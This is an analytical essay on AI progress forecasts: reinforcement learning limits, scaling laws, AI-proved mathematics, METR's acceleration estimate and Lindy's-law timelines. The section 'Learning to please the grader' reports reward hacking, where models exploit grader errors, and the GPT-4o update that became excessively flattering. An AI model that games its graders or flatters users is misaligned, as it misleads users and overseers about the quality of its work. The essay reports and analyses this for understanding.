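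In the year after Ord's essay, agents' scores on freelance projects rose steeply, and models wrote proofs of famous open problems. The essay might have led one to expect a slowdown, but its arithmetic could still be right, because Ord calculated what more of the same training would require, whereas companies could also improve the training method, the environments and the pretrained model. They publish too little about their computing to show how much each contributed. Some of the best results, such as GPT-6 Astra's $19,000 run on ARC-AGI-3, did rely on expensive thinking, as Ord expected.

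The estimate is therefore a poor basis for a confident long-range forecast. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, used it in arguing that AGI had less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, but the fact that one way of improving models needs a lot of resources doesn't limit all the others.

### Grading without an answer key

Developers have several ways to reward work that a program cannot check. The oldest in common use is the reward model trained on people's preferences, which gives each answer a score, R. Training sets the scores so that

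chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 50%. If the first score is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. The reward model can then grade millions of answers that nobody has read. This worked very well for ordinary requests. In 2022 people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

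A developer can also use a general language model as the judge. *CARE-RL* describes how researchers have moved toward rubrics, which break the judgment into explicit criteria, because an overall mark out of ten tends to be vague. For the law firm's accounts, one criterion might be that the agent found the $23,500 of misclassified fees, and another that it opened the document on recovering costs. An agent that meets 11 of 24 criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets 8, even though both failed the task. Gunjal and colleagues, cited in *CARE-RL*, reported in 2025 that in the best case, training with rubrics raised scores on a test of medical answers by more than a quarter compared with training on a judge's overall mark.

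So rubrics could reward the kind of investigation that Muse Spark skipped. But whoever writes the criteria has to know what a good investigation would find. That is feasible for an invented company with a planted error, but much harder for a research question that nobody has answered. Patel's complaint also applies here, because experts have to write new criteria for each kind of work.

Training on real outcomes requires no judge, and some outcomes arrive quickly. Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which of its suggested edits programmers accept. Other outcomes can take years. Jerry Tworek, who led the development of o1 and o3 at OpenAI, gave the examples of a book's sales and a founder's early decision in a January 2026 interview, summarized in *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026). The founder may wait five to ten years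 to learn whether the decision was good, and even then a good result may have been luck.

In his June 2026 essay, Patel suggested two ways to get more from scarce experience. One applies context distillation to a long work session instead of a document. This needs no outside grader and gives feedback on every word, but it can only preserve what the model learned during the session, including its mistakes. His more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practices there. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, learned in a similar way. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice, because it had practiced dozens of imagined steps for each real one. An office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game, and an agent that practiced in an inaccurate simulation would learn skills that don't fit its real job.

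### Learning to please the grader

All these graders make mistakes, and models tend to learn to exploit them during training. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at a task that is far beyond it, and a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad work. There is a 96% chance that at least one attempt passes. Since all the attempts are bad, training rewards only the ones that fooled the judge. This problem, known as reward hacking, is therefore worst on the hardest tasks, where developers most want the model to improve.

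In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI trained language models to score well with one reward model, and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences. Both scores rose at first, but with more training the larger model's score began to fall while the other kept rising. Developers usually limit the damage by penalizing a model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, but the penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

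The same thing has happened in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards, and concluded that these ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This is a problem for Patel's picture of 2027, in which a user gives an agent a thumbs up at the end of a week's work and the model absorbs what the agent learned. The user may like the work because it is good or because it tells them what they wanted to hear.

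Inconsistent graders are less dangerous than biased ones. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues recount. A model could still learn from enough such reviews because random errors average out, but a consistent preference for confident prose or long lists of references would remain no matter how many reviews were used.

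The quality of AI judges varies a lot with the task. The Center for AI Safety's AI judges scored freelance work far too high, but the AI reviewers in the CRUX research test rejected the agents' papers for many of the same reasons the human experts did. So a fairly good grader for research may already exist, but these results don't show whether it would stay good if a developer trained an agent for months to score well with it.

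### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its main evidence is the CRUX research test, in which agents did the engineering but had both papers rejected. This result bears on the hope that automated researchers will invent whatever AI still lacks. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argued that training on verifiable tasks would speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, without producing explosive progress. If agents did half of all research 100 times faster and people did the rest at their old speed, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

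Tworek's doubts come from his time inside OpenAI. He had been one of the company's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on his new company. He watched scores climb without a matching rise in reliability outside the laboratory. He came to think that training tasks and benchmarks share the same limitation, since researchers design both around abilities they have already thought of.

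Tworek does not think reinforcement learning has failed. In January he said there were basically no limits to how good a model could get at what it trains on, but that performance elsewhere was "probably not that great". He found that when a model got stuck, it became hopeless quite quickly because it had no way to update what it knew. He and Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, have since founded Core Automation to look for an architecture that keeps learning while in use, which may retain parts of the transformer. Tworek thinks reinforcement learning is probably only one of several methods a machine needs, because people learn to kick a ball by trial and error but learn mathematics largely by reading and thinking, with no reward after each step.

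Tworek knows this kind of training as well as anyone, and his new view goes against his own earlier work. But he now runs a company that depends on that view being right, and his expectation for 2025 was badly wrong. Later evidence for his remark about models getting stuck is also mixed. In the summer of 2026, the CRUX agents failed to abandon approaches that weren't working, but by September GPT-6 Astra could experiment with an unfamiliar game until it worked out the rules.

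The freelance projects are the best evidence against a strong version of either position. People grade them because no program can, and the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Training has evidently improved at least some work of this kind. But the projects are easier to train for than research. Each has a complete brief, and a developer could collect thousands of similar briefs with finished examples and write a rubric for each. Anthropic has not published enough about Fable 5.2's training to show whether the model was trained on such work or applied skills it learned from other tasks. Patel would expect that it was trained on such work, while the companies' larger bet depends on skills carrying over from other tasks.

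These scores also don't show whether the gap is growing. Verifiable benchmarks have a ceiling of 100%, and once models reach it, any progress on open-ended work makes the gap look smaller. A better measure would grade the same work twice, once with automatic tests and once with experts who judge the whole result. METR has found that agents do substantially worse under the expert grading. Repeating that comparison with each new generation of models would show whether the difference is widening.

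## Why do others expect the current approach to be enough?

Many researchers accept that agents do worse when experts judge the whole result, but still expect ordinary development to close the gap. They have several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve as developers make it larger or train it on more text. It measures improvement by the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over a large sample of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

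L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the data would need about 100 times the computing power. Its loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81, so the avoidable part (the last two terms) would halve. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token would rise from 14.4% to 16.3%, and under the formula no model could exceed 18.5%. These figures are only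 an illustration, because other researchers later re-estimated the constants and got somewhat different values.

The gains from scaling have been impressively regular. In Patel's 2023 debate on scaling, the character Believer points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But an employer can't tell from a loss of 1.81 whether an agent can close a firm's books, because the loss is an average over all tokens. A report that includes the law firm's $23,500 error and one that omits it might differ in only a few dozen tokens, and those tokens count no more toward the loss than the ones in the client's address. Patel's Skeptic adds that models already predicted text better than people in 2023, when GPT-4 could complete only 1.7% of the real programming tasks in a benchmark called SWE-bench.

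A small fall in loss can also mean a large gain on real work, because errors compound over a long job. So the scaling law is good evidence that bigger models will predict text better, but only tests on real work can show how much more useful that makes them. The law also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning has no equally well-tested law, so estimates like Ord's million-fold figure rely heavily on guesswork.

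### Data and computing power in 2026

The formula requires data to grow with the model. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text was roughly 300 trillion. Another hundredfold increase in computing power, split evenly so that weights and data each grow tenfold, would use about half of that stock. A further hundredfold increase would need about five times the estimated stock.

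Running out of text is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because by then there would be little left to gain from predicting text better. For a model of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.73, only 0.04 above the minimum. This small remaining gain weakens any case that rests entirely on pretraining, since agents still fail at most freelance projects. Developers have turned to reinforcement learning partly because it needs tasks and graders instead of more text.

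The world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months in 2026, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). At that pace it grows about 3.3-fold a year and a hundredfold in just under four years. Companies use much of this capacity to serve customers, so the largest training runs may grow more slowly. Patel's Believer argued in 2023 that the world could afford a model 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4 for less than 1% of its annual output. A 10,000-fold increase would take nearly eight years at the 2026 pace, and growth may not stay that fast for so long.

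### Sutton's bitter lesson

Supporters of scaling quote Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) more often than any other essay, though Sutton himself objects to freezing a model after training. He argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on knowledge built in by people. In chess, programs that searched very large numbers of moves beat programs designed around how experts think. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition and computer vision, learned statistics replaced hand-made rules about sounds and shapes. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but experts have to keep adding knowledge by hand.

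Language models look like another example, because next-word prediction has handled language far better than grammars written by linguists. But in a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said he doubted that language models were the way forward. He thinks they learn to imitate people but should learn from the consequences of their own actions instead.

His two positions are consistent because the lesson favors methods that keep improving as computing grows, whereas human text is finite and comes from human knowledge. He writes in the essay that we want agents that "can discover like we can", rather than agents that merely contain what people have found. Sutton sees pretraining on the internet as partly another way of building in human knowledge, though on a much larger scale than any expert could manage by hand.

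Reinforcement learning has since brought language models closer to what Sutton wants, because an agent that practices fixing software learns from the results of its attempts. But people still design many of the practice environments and write the grading criteria, which he would presumably see as more hand-engineering.

The lesson is also consistent with AI needing new ideas. Self-play and the transformer were both new, and they succeeded because they let programs make good use of more computation. The history Sutton describes is therefore a reason to doubt Marcus's proposal to add hand-built symbolic rules, but a much weaker reason to prefer today's agents to a new learning method that also improves with scale.

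### Limits that disappeared

Newer models have overcome some of the seemingly fundamental limits that critics saw in earlier ones. In 2019, GPT-2 could write mostly grammatical English but soon became incoherent. One could reasonably have concluded that a program choosing one word at a time would never write a coherent essay, but GPT-3.5 did so within a few years, after more scaling and training on human preferences. Patel also points out that the psychologist Steven Pinker described failures of common sense in ChatGPT, and GPT-4 fixed them about a month later.

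Patel's Believer compares this with evolution. According to research by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect from a primate brain of its size. A chimpanzee's weaknesses might have looked fundamental too, until a brain built on much the same plan became about three times larger. One weakness of the comparison is that a chimpanzee's brain already learns throughout life, so evolution was enlarging a brain that had the ability today's models are said to lack.

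Making models larger was not enough to overcome some limits. OpenAI's models, for example, made little progress on Chollet's grid puzzles until the company introduced reasoning training. The record supports the view that development removes limits, but some of that development consisted of substantial new methods.

Unreliability limits current AI, but it seems possible to reduce it gradually. *METR Time Horizons* measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It reports that this horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with every seven months in METR's older estimate. METR's curve, which relates task length to the chance of success, gives a rough idea of what the faster pace could mean for a demanding job. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an employer wants it to succeed at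 eight-hour tasks 99% of the time. If the curve's steepness, b, is 1, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 800 hours, which would take 20 months at the faster pace. If b is 0.5, it would have to reach about 78,000 hours, which would take about three and a half years at the same pace.

This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that real work is as tidy as METR's tasks. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the calculation shows that unreliable agents can become reliable without a fundamentally new approach.

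Memory is harder to classify. If the problem is that an agent can't hold enough information, larger context windows will help. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about five million words in a working year, which is several times what a million-token window can hold but would fit in a ten-million-token window. But if Byrnes is right that some understanding requires changing the model's weights, a larger window would not be enough.

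Poor sample efficiency is the best example of a limit that scale has not removed. Patel's Skeptic says that a child who learns that the Earth goes around the Sun immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model has to be trained on the same idea many times in different contexts. Scaling has mostly worked around this by supplying more examples, which will not help when few examples exist, as with the habits of one client.

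### What AI-written mathematics shows about new ideas

Even if the current approach lacks something, AI systems might help find it. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 have made the old objection that language models only recombine what others have written much harder to defend.

On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about coloring the points of a network in which each link has a rule that determines the color of one end from the color of the other. If some coloring satisfies all the rules, a program can easily find it by trying colors for one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the problem is much harder when even the best coloring breaks a few rules. With enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell a network where 99% of the rules can hold from one where only 1% can,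 which means that the task is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method. The result implies that many standard approximation methods are already about as good as efficient methods can be.

Proofs of this kind often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down an answer so that checking a few random places will expose a false one. Researchers had tried several known codes. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a strange recursive construction. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it, and she thought a more natural proof might exist.

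Moshkovitz wrote this on the night of the release, when almost nobody had understood the proof, so it is a first impression. But she knew the earlier attempts as well as anyone, and the construction was new to her.

Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students, Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo, were also working on the problem and had already proved a weaker statement using a new code of their own, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). On September 11, Minzer heard rumors that OpenAI had a proof of the full conjecture, and the three then prepared their 95-page paper in three days. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) also describes this race. Because the rumors came before the paper, OpenAI's system probably did not get its main idea from the three mathematicians. This suggests that the system could produce the kind of new idea that the problem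 required of human experts.

Matrix multiplication is a second example. The usual school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. Since 1990, researchers had lowered the best known exponent by less than 0.01, to about 2.37, mostly by refining one family of methods. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 2.25 (9/4), which Aaronson said used "a completely different approach". Another result in the release contradicted what most experts had expected, showing that a conventional source of answers is enough to guide a quantum computer through any quantum operation. An AI system that only followed the experts' best guesses would have been less likely to look for this proof.

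In November an AI also proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that old problems were "dropping like flies". The human contribution to such results varies. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses how much earlier human research went into OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this is a weak argument against AI's originality.

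A more important limitation is that a program can check mathematics automatically. Lean, the proof checker used for the Unique Games proof, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. An AI system can therefore try a strange idea and check the resulting proof without asking an expert. However, not every result in the October release had a Lean version, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 the next day because of sign errors.

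Research on learning methods is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than a freelance project. Suppose an agent designs a network that updates its weights while in use. The agent can train a small version and measure whether it learns new tasks and remembers old ones. This takes more resources than checking a proof and gives a less certain answer, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The measurement can also miss the ability that matters, as the comparison of eight continual learning methods showed. Still, a good test would let agents try ideas that no human researcher would consider worth the time.

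### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of AI research, but this does not necessarily speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the report.

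According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the estimate. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025, using both released and unreleased models.

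| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

METR found a lower figure when it included other developers, and considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models.

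METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but much less certain about its guess of AI's contribution. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the rate to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and it was the largest single reason they moved their forecasts for automated AI research earlier.

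### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the reasons for the 80% figure are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

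Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the question that matters most here. METR had little obvious reason to exaggerate, and it published its confidence intervals and disclosed a possible conflict of interest involving one staff member. But several explanations fit the public data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training, but later. If AI assistance had separately doubled the rate of progress across the industry, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not.

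METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about why progress has stayed fast since then. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a compromise that also fits the graph well, in which the Mythos models brought a single jump and progress then continued at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. More data should help show which explanation is right. A delayed benefit from reasoning training would probably leave Anthropic on a new, steady trend, as it did OpenAI, while growing help from AI should make progress keep speeding up.

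The size of the implied effect on researchers is another reason for caution. Cotra explains that AI can improve through more training compute or through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose their output depends equally on labor and experimental computing:

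research output = √(labor × computing for experiments)

Tripling output with the same computing would then require nine times as much labor. Cotra very roughly estimates ten times, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

A tenfold increase in productivity would require AI to speed up at least 90% of the work, because the steps it cannot speed up limit the overall gain. Either AI already helps with most parts of research, including some of the thinking, or one of the estimates is too high. Self-reports are weak evidence about which is true, because researchers can easily mistake running more experiments for making more progress.

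Another limitation is that progress on the index could double while an ability that no benchmark tests hardly improves. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, although METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Can AI find an idea that it lacks?

Patel doubts that AI systems doing research could invent a child's ability to learn if they lack that ability themselves. In its strongest form, his objection would mean that AI systems cannot find a better way to learn until they already have one.

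That version of the objection is wrong, because a system can design something with an ability it lacks itself. For example, a current model with frozen weights can easily write the update rule that let Byrnes's Atari program learn from experience, since the rule takes only a few lines of code. The learning would happen in the new system. A group of agents can also keep its code and experimental results outside the models, and a company can train the next generation of models on what the agents find. The AI-written proofs are further evidence against the objection, because they contain constructions that experts had not found after years of work.

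Human researchers can also help AI make the discovery, supplying the judgment while agents write the code and run the experiments. METR's estimate is about such teams. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change.

A weaker version of Patel's objection is more convincing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. The CRUX agents were good at engineering but had poor research judgment. A major new idea probably depends more on that judgment than a routine improvement does. In an online discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, someone who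 develops products with AI reported testing many more ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Experts were already divided over this in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report by Newman, Khan and colleagues, says that some observers saw the growing use of AI as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If METR is even roughly right, the evidence from 2026 is hard to reconcile with the second view. But most of the measured progress could be refinements to the current approach, and the rate of refinement could double without a doubling in the rate at which people or agents find new ways to learn.

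How much AI helps therefore depends on why the idea is still missing. Researchers may already have good candidates but lack the time to build and test them all, and agents now do that kind of work well. If nobody has thought of the right approach, agents would have to propose it themselves, and a reliable way to measure learning on the job would help them more than faster coding.

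## If a new idea is needed, how long would it take to arrive?

Forecasters can't predict exactly when a new idea will arrive, but they can look at how often ideas of a similar size have arrived before. In a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used this record to argue that even people who consider language models a dead end should expect a fair chance of a replacement within a few years.

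He starts with a rough list of the discoveries that led to today's models.

| Date | Discovery |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | The multi-layer perceptron, a neural network with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer and large language models |
| 2022 | Training on human preferences, and chatbots |
| 2024 | Reasoning in written steps, with more computing power for each answer |

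Alexander treats this list as a family tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI would split off. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that AI went wrong with the transformer, so in their view it needs one more discovery of about that size. Someone with deeper doubts might think it needs one as large as deep learning. In 2026 the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen, and Alexander bases the estimate on these two ages alone.

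### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians theorized that a show that had run for two years would run for another two. By this rule, the transformer would last about nine more years and deep learning about sixteen.

The rule also gives odds for shorter periods. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the transformer's reign. If a successor arrives within three years, the reign will last at most twelve years in total, and the nine years so far will be at least three quarters of it. The present must then fall in the last quarter of the reign, which has a 25% chance. For something of age a, the chance of a successor within t years is

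P = t / (a + t)

With a = 9, this gives a 25% chance within three years and 50% within nine. With a = 16, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will take about three to five years. On his figures, needing a breakthrough is therefore a poor reason to assume AGI is far off.

The same formula leaves a 25% chance that the transformer will still have no successor after 27 more years. Under this formula the average wait is infinite, so "nine more years" can only be a median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, defines the law in terms of the average instead. It shows that if the average remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a curve called a power law. If the average remaining life equals the age, a,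 the chance of a successor within t years becomes 1 − (a/(a + t))². For the transformer, that gives a 44% chance within three years and a median wait of less than four years, compared with nine in Alexander's version.

Some of his readers complained that the forecast keeps moving. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, Lindy's law would have predicted that it would last one more year. If it has no successor by 2033, the law will predict another sixteen. Lengthening the forecast this way can be reasonable when we know nothing about how often something happens. A video-game player waiting for a rare item should suspect more with each hour that the item is rarer than she thought. But someone waiting for a bus that comes every 20 minutes should expect a shorter remaining wait the longer she has waited.

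A formula called the Weibull distribution covers both cases. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) uses it to study how quickly facts in a database go out of date. The chance that something lasts longer than t years is

exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

where τ sets the time scale and κ the pattern. If κ is 1, the chance of ending is the same every year. If it is below 1, old things become safer, as in Lindy's law, and if it is above 1, they wear out. The paper leaves it to the data to show which pattern applies.

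The choice of κ makes little difference for AI at the moment. If τ is 20 years, a gap between large discoveries that has already lasted nine years has a 10%, 14% or 15% chance of ending within the next three years, for κ = 0.5, 1 or 2 respectively. For a gap that has lasted 20 years, however, the chances are 7%, 14% and 28%. Alexander's list has too few gaps to show which κ is right.

The law gives mixed results on the longest of those gaps, which followed the multi-layer perceptron. In 1975 it would have predicted the next landmark for 1983, 27 years too early. In 1990 it would have predicted 2013, only three years too late. For any completed gap, the law's median is too early in the first half and too late in the second. These errors balance over the whole gap, but anyone using the law cannot know which half they are in.

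### How much history should count?

An obvious alternative is to assume that large discoveries arrive at a constant average rate. Alexander's list has three large ones from 1967 on (the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer), or three in 59 years. If λ is the yearly rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 3/59, the chance is about 14% for three years, well below the 25% from Lindy's law.

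The two methods are more closely related than they look. Suppose the rate is constant but unknown, and a forecaster starts out thinking that every order of magnitude is equally plausible. If n discoveries have occurred in the past T years, the chance of another within t years works out at

P = 1 − (T/(T + t))^n

One discovery in nine years gives 25%, the same as Lindy's law, and three in 59 years give 14%. So the disagreement is mostly about how much history to count. Alexander's estimate leaves out the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning, when computers were far slower and the field was far smaller. That is sensible if the old conditions no longer apply, but the estimate then depends on a single data point.

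Different lists change the answer even more.

| Method | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, starting from the transformer | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Lindy's law, starting from deep learning | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Constant rate, three large discoveries from 1967 on | 14% | 22% | 40% |
| Constant rate, leaving out the 1967 discovery that starts the clock | 10% | 16% | 29% |
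| Constant rate, counting 2017, 2022 and 2024 in the 16 years since 2010 | 43% | 61% | 85% |

Counting 1967 itself is questionable, because a period that starts on the date of a discovery is guaranteed to contain one. The last row gives training on human preferences the same weight as the transformer, though another discovery like preference training would not satisfy a critic who wants a new architecture.

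Alexander's dates are debatable too. One reader asked what had happened in 2010, apart from the use of graphics chips to train larger networks, and suggested a network design from 2015 instead. Using the 2015 date would raise the three-year chance of an advance as large as deep learning from 16% to 21%. The list also leaves out backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight in a network. Adding it to the three large discoveries raises the constant-rate estimate from 14% to 18%.

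A more serious problem is that the next large idea may not be the one AGI needs. In 2010, some people thought AI was missing something. Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning training have arrived since then, and critics still think something is missing. If AGI needs two more ideas as large as the transformer, the constant-rate estimate of the chance that both arrive within three years is about 1%, compared with 14% for one idea. Within ten years, it is about 9%, compared with 40%. Alexander's argument works much better for someone who thinks AI lacks a single known ability, such as learning on the job, than for someone who thinks nobody yet knows how many abilities are missing.

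### More researchers and harder problems

Easy discoveries tend to come first, so the next one could take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields usually add researchers as their problems get harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems have begun to help them. He therefore expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law predicts and calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

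His argument does not quite support that. If the time between advances stays about constant, the constant-rate method is the natural one to use, and it gives lower chances over the next ten years than Lindy's law does. The wait would be shorter only if research effort outpaced the growing difficulty.

Suppose research effort doubles every three years, and the transformer's age is measured in effort instead of years. If effort was one unit per year in 2017, it would reach eight by 2026 and sixteen by 2029. The next three years would then contain slightly more research than the previous nine, in a ratio of eight to seven. Lindy's law gives 8/(7 + 8), or about 53%, instead of 25%. But if each unit of effort also becomes half as productive every three years, the two trends cancel and the figure returns to 25%. The doubling time is invented, and nobody has good data on how fast ideas in AI are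 getting harder to find.

It also matters what these researchers are working on. Alexander thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If so, most of the field's growth has done little to speed up the search. François Chollet has said that OpenAI's success delayed AGI by five to ten years, by leading companies to stop publishing their best research and by drawing attention away from other approaches. Since then, LeCun, Sutskever, Tworek and Sutton have started or joined companies looking for alternatives. Effort on new ideas is probably growing quickly, though from a small base.

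If scaling stopped producing progress, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, before progress resumes. One of his readers thought a stall was more likely to cause a financial crash and cut research funding. Another thought companies could keep improving existing models with further training, which would spread the disruption over six to twelve months. Alexander's forecast depends on at least one of the existing proposals working, and there is no record of similar stalls to show how likely that is.

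Cheaper computing is a better reason to expect the search to speed up. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost around $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A small group could then afford many experiments at that scale. But the participant did not think cheap computing alone should raise the chance of a much better paradigm within ten years above about 25%.

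### From discovery to use

A discovery also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the next delay could be much shorter, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up and now have the computers they need. If somebody found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain.

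However, counting only the years until ChatGPT understates how long a new idea takes to handle open-ended work. ChatGPT was popular, but it could not do such work reliably. Nine years after the transformer, the best agent still fails at nearly three in five freelance projects. If the next paradigm followed the same path, it might produce a successful chatbot within two years and still need many more to do what its inventors hoped.

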